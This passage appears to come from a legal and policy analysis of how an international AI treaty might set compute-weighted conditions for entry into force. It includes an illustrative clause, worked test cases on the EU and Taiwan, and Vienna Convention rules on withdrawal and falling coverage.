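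A list's greatest weakness is that a single named state can keep the treaty from ever entering into force by refusing to ratify. During the test-ban talks, many governments were interested in a compromise that kept the full list but let each ratifying state waive the requirement for itself. Willing states could then have applied the ban among themselves. An AI treaty that named the United States and China could include such a waiver. It would help with duties that are useful even when one state carries them out alone, such as reporting data centres, but a government would be unlikely to waive the requirement for a training cap that its main rival had refused.

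### States with little compute

Compute weights give most countries almost no influence over when a treaty begins, although a serious AI accident could harm them too. Similarly, the parties to the nuclear prohibition treaty declared in 2025 that nuclear weapons threaten all states, including those that neither have them nor rely on them for protection, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). On this view, weighting an AI treaty by compute gives the most power to the states that create the risk.

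The usual answer is to add a minimum number of ratifications. Suppose a treaty needs 55% of compute and any 60 of the 193 members of the United Nations. The United States could no longer bring it into force with only a few partners, but smaller states could block it only if 134 states refused to ratify. Raising the minimum to 129, about two thirds, would let any 65 states block it together. That would give smaller states bargaining power as a group, but the treaty would take longer to enter into force. If the aim is to represent the people exposed to the risk, a minimum share of world population would do so better than a count, which gives Tuvalu the same weight as India.

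A count condition cannot make the states with the most compute join, so it does more to protect smaller states from a treaty they dislike than from AI itself. Smaller states might gain more from a say in how the treaty is run once it is in force. The test-ban treaty divides the world into six regions and reserves seats for each on its executive council, so states with no nuclear programme would help to run it. An AI treaty could make entry into force depend only on the states with the most compute and guarantee the others a share of the votes in the body that sets the treaty's limits.

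## How would the clause be written, and what follows once it is met?

A usable clause would take every state's weight from one agreed table and state what happens if ratifying states fall short of the quota. Once the treaty is in force, a fall in its parties' share of the world's compute would probably not end it under the general law of treaties, so drafters who want a fall to have consequences must write them into the text.

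### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration for a treaty that counts chips by territory and that a conference adopts in mid-2027. No treaty or proposal contains it. The Panel is the group of experts who certify the shares.

> 1. This Agreement enters into force on 1 January 2029, or on the ninetieth day after States meet the conditions in paragraph 2, whichever is later.
> 2. States meet the conditions on the first day when at least thirty States have ratified and the weights of those States in the current table add up to at least 75%.
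> 3. A State's weight is its share of the world's working AI compute, in H100-equivalents, counting only sites that the State can inspect. Annex A gives the weights on 31 December 2026 and is the current table until the Panel publishes one for 31 December 2028. The Panel then replaces the table every two years.
> 4. After each ratification and each new table, the Panel certifies to the depositary whether States have met the conditions. Only proof of fraud can reopen a certificate.
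> 5. Ratification by a regional organisation does not count towards the number of States or their total weight.
> 6. A State may withdraw its ratification until States meet the conditions, but not between then and entry into force.
> 7. If States have not met the conditions by 31 December 2031, two thirds of those that have ratified may lower the 75% once, to no less than 65%. The lower figure applies after ninety days, during which any State that has ratified may withdraw its ratification.

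| Phrase | Drafting error it prevents |
|---|---|
| "1 January 2029 … whichever is later" | Duties that begin before governments have passed the necessary laws, or a fixed date that arrives with the conditions unmet |
| "at least thirty" | Two large holders starting a global treaty by themselves |
| "in the current table" | Adding up weights from different dates |
| "at least 75%" | A dispute over a total of exactly 75%, and a quota that the United States could meet alone with its 72% |
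| "working" | Weight for chips that are in storage or on their way to a buyer |
| "until the Panel publishes" | A period with no valid weights, which an opponent could prolong |
| "and each new table" | Doubt about whether new figures can meet the quota without a new ratification |
| "but not between then and entry into force" | A pivotal state cancelling its ratification during the waiting period |
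| "once, to no less than 65%" | Repeated cuts that leave most compute outside |
| "any of them may withdraw" | Holding early ratifiers to a treaty with less coverage than they accepted |

The word "working" matters because it affects whether new chips waiting in warehouses count. At early 2026 sales rates, two weeks of those chips would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 3% of the world's stock. Most of them might be in Taiwan, where companies package the chips.

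The Panel could start work as soon as the conference adopts the treaty, because clauses on entry into force already apply from then.

### Three test cases

Suppose Annex A records the current estimates by location, with 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else.

**The two largest holders ratify.** The United States and China, which have 82% of the weight, ratify on 1 March 2028. The conditions are not met until the thirtieth state ratifies on 1 June. Ninety days later is 30 August, which is before the treaty's earliest start date, so it starts on that date, 1 January 2029. If the thirtieth state had ratified on 1 November instead, the treaty would have started on 30 January 2029.

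Given the errors in the data, the two countries' true share could be as low as 71%. The agreed table fixes it at 82%, but a government might later argue that it ratified because of a wrong figure. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state challenge its consent to a treaty if a factual error was an essential basis for that consent, unless the circumstances had put the state on notice of a possible error. Printing the uncertainty ranges in Annex A would give that notice.

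If the largest holder stays out and every other state ratifies, the ratifying states together have only 28% of the compute. The treaty never takes effect, even if the quota is lowered to 65%. The quota is meant to prevent the treaty from taking effect without the largest holder, but it leaves the ratifying states with a weak interim obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, their duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose lasts only while its entry into force is "not unduly delayed". Willing states can make a firmer commitment under Article 25 by applying parts of the treaty provisionally, if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree. Provisional application would suit a duty to report data centres better than a cap on training.

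Paragraph 7 helps only when the ratified total falls just short of the quota. Suppose the United States and 29 small states have ratified, with 73% of compute between them, and twenty or more of the small states vote to lower the quota to 70%. If the United States did not want to be bound without China, it could withdraw within the ninety days, and the total would drop to 1%. The small states therefore cannot use the vote to bind the United States against its will.

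**Compute holdings shift before the last ratification.** The United States and 28 small states have ratified, and state D, which has been building compute quickly, is considering whether to be the thirtieth.

| | Table for 2026 | Table for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 66% |
| 28 small states | 2% | 2% |
| D | 2% | 6% |
| Total | 76% | 74% |

The Panel publishes the second table on 1 April 2029. If D ratifies on 1 March, the first table still applies, the total is 76%, and the treaty enters into force on 30 May. The new table does not undo this. If D waits until 2 April, the total is 74% and the treaty cannot enter into force until another state ratifies. Fixing each weight on the day of ratification would have given a misleading 80%.

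D can therefore decide whether the treaty starts by choosing its month, although every government can at least see the date coming.

### The European Union and its members

Suppose the United States, which has 72% of compute, has ratified, and so have EU members that together have 2%. The EU itself, which has 5% as a whole, then ratifies.

| Method | Total | 75% met? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the EU's 5% to its members' 2% | 79% | Yes |
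| Count the whole EU once | 77% | Yes |
| Count only members that have ratified | 74% | No |

The first method counts some chips twice. The Montreal Protocol's rule on regional organisations, reproduced by UNEP, would prevent this. Choosing between the other two methods is harder. Paragraph 5 uses the third because national governments would have to open the sites to inspectors. EU law also leaves national security to the member states, so an EU ratification might not cover a member's military data centres.

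The drawback is that the treaty may start late, because it might cover 77% of compute while the Panel could certify only 74%. That seems better than starting too early. If a treaty dealt only with matters on which the EU acts alone, such as trade, EU members might never ratify separately. The drafters should then count all of the EU's compute once, when the EU ratifies. Under either method, the EU and its 27 members should count as 27 states towards the thirty, not 28.

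### Taiwan

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and the depositary may refuse its ratification. The UN Secretary-General refused one in 2007, when Taiwan tried to join the convention on discrimination against women. China claims the island, and under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention a treaty normally binds a party for its entire territory, but Beijing could not send inspectors to a data centre in Taiwan.

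There is no good public estimate of Taiwan's compute. Suppose Taiwan has 2% of the world total, and that the states that have ratified, which do not include China, have 74%.

| Treatment of Taiwan's chips | Ratifying states' share |
|---|---|
| Credit them to China | 74% |
| Keep them in the world total but credit them to nobody | 74% |
| Leave them out of the world total | 75.5% |
| Count them once Taiwan accepts the treaty's duties | 76% |

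Leaving the chips out of the total would meet the quota just by ignoring compute that exists. Crediting them to China makes no difference here, but it could at a higher quota. If the quota were 83%, the United States and China would be one point short without the chips, and crediting them to China would close the gap with compute that neither country could inspect.

Paragraph 3 leads to the second treatment because it credits a state only with sites that the state can inspect. It also avoids any statement about who owns Taiwan, though Beijing might still object to a table that left the island out of China's figure.

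Taiwan could accept the rules through a separate document. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in a Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity", and China is a member of both. A similar arrangement for AI would be worth having even if Taiwan's chips never counted towards the quota, because members could hardly restrict chip supplies to outsiders without the help of the Taiwanese companies that package the chips.

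### Does the treaty end if coverage falls?

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because the number of parties drops below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The International Law Commission (1966) reasoned in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that a condition for entry into force concerns only how a treaty starts, and that negotiators who want the minimum to keep applying can easily say so in the treaty. Some treaties do this, such as the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which ends if it has fewer than six parties.

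Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties mentions only the number of parties. An AI treaty could keep all its parties while their share of compute fell from 76% to 55% because outsiders had built more. The treaty would probably still remain in force, since Article 42 allows a treaty to end only under its own provisions or the convention's, and neither would cover a falling share unless the drafters had added a rule.

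A government that wanted to leave might instead rely on Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. The quota would help its case, as evidence that wide coverage was an essential basis of its consent. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and everyone expects compute to grow outside the treaty. The change must also radically transform the duties that remain, whereas a training cap would stay as strict as before. The commission noted that national courts had often accepted the principle but had always declined to apply it.

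### Three responses to a fall

Coverage could fall quickly. If members' compute stayed flat for a year while outsiders' grew 2.6-fold, the recent world rate, coverage would drop from 76% to 55%. The same drop would take about three and a half years if the ratio of members' to outsiders' compute instead fell each year by the factor at which the American ratio has recently risen. A training cap might contribute to the decline, because developers under it would have less reason to buy chips.

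| Response | Where it fits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Safety standards, which make each developer safer whatever others do | Under a training ban, members keep paying while outsiders catch up |
| Review conference | Treaties whose members could still recruit outsiders or cut their chip supplies | Members may not agree on anything |
| Suspension of costly duties | Duties that states accept only if their rivals share them | Models trained during the suspension still exist afterwards |

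Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. In the gradual case, coverage would already be 59% when the first one met. A conference called automatically when a new table shows coverage below 65% would usually meet sooner.

The treaty on chemical cargo, reproduced in *2010 HNS Convention Consolidated text* (2018), offers a loose precedent for suspension. Its separate account for liquefied natural gas starts only when members receive more than 20 million tonnes a year, and until then that cargo can come under the general account. An AI treaty could likewise start its reporting duties at 75% coverage and its training cap only at 90%.

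The cargo treaty also ends if the cargo it covers falls to three quarters of the amount it needed to take effect. With a 75% quota, the same ratio would end the agreement at about 56%. A gap like this keeps duties from switching on and off with each new table.

Under Article 72, parties to a suspended treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. This is less reassuring for AI than for most subjects, because a training run the size of Grok 4's could take 90 days or less. If suspension were automatic, a member that wanted to escape the cap could also help trigger it by encouraging its companies to build in non-member states, which would lower the treaty's coverage. For a training ban, it is probably better to call a conference automatically but suspend the cap only by vote, after several months' notice.

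### When a large holder leaves

If the United States and China were the only large members and the United States left, coverage would fall from 82% to about 10%. The treaty would still bind China unless it used its own right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state would have to hand over or disable every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and it could face sanctions or even military action if it later pursued superintelligence. This might restrain a state with few chips, but the United States had about 22 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, worth roughly $780 billion at the price of Colossus's hardware, and no other state could make it give them up.

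The draft's commentary concedes that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It suggests stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Neither government seems likely to accept a switch that its rival could use in a crisis.

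The cargo treaty has a more modest remedy. If its assembly decides that one state's departure will significantly raise the others' contributions, any of them can leave on the same date with at least 120 days' notice. Without such a rule, a government that took 90 days to react to a rival's notice would stay bound for 90 days longer than the rival. A matching exit would make joining safer, and might discourage a large holder from leaving, since its departure would free its rivals too. But it would also make one departure more likely to end the whole arrangement. *Article XV*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States withdrew in 2019 and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

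A large holder could also stay in the treaty and break it. Article 60 lets any other party suspend its own duties towards everyone if a serious breach radically changes every party's position. The International Law Commission wrote this rule with disarmament treaties in mind, where a state might otherwise have to stay disarmed while a violator armed. A secret American or Chinese training run far above the cap would probably be such a breach. Growth in outsiders' compute would not count as a breach, because outsiders have no duties under the treaty.
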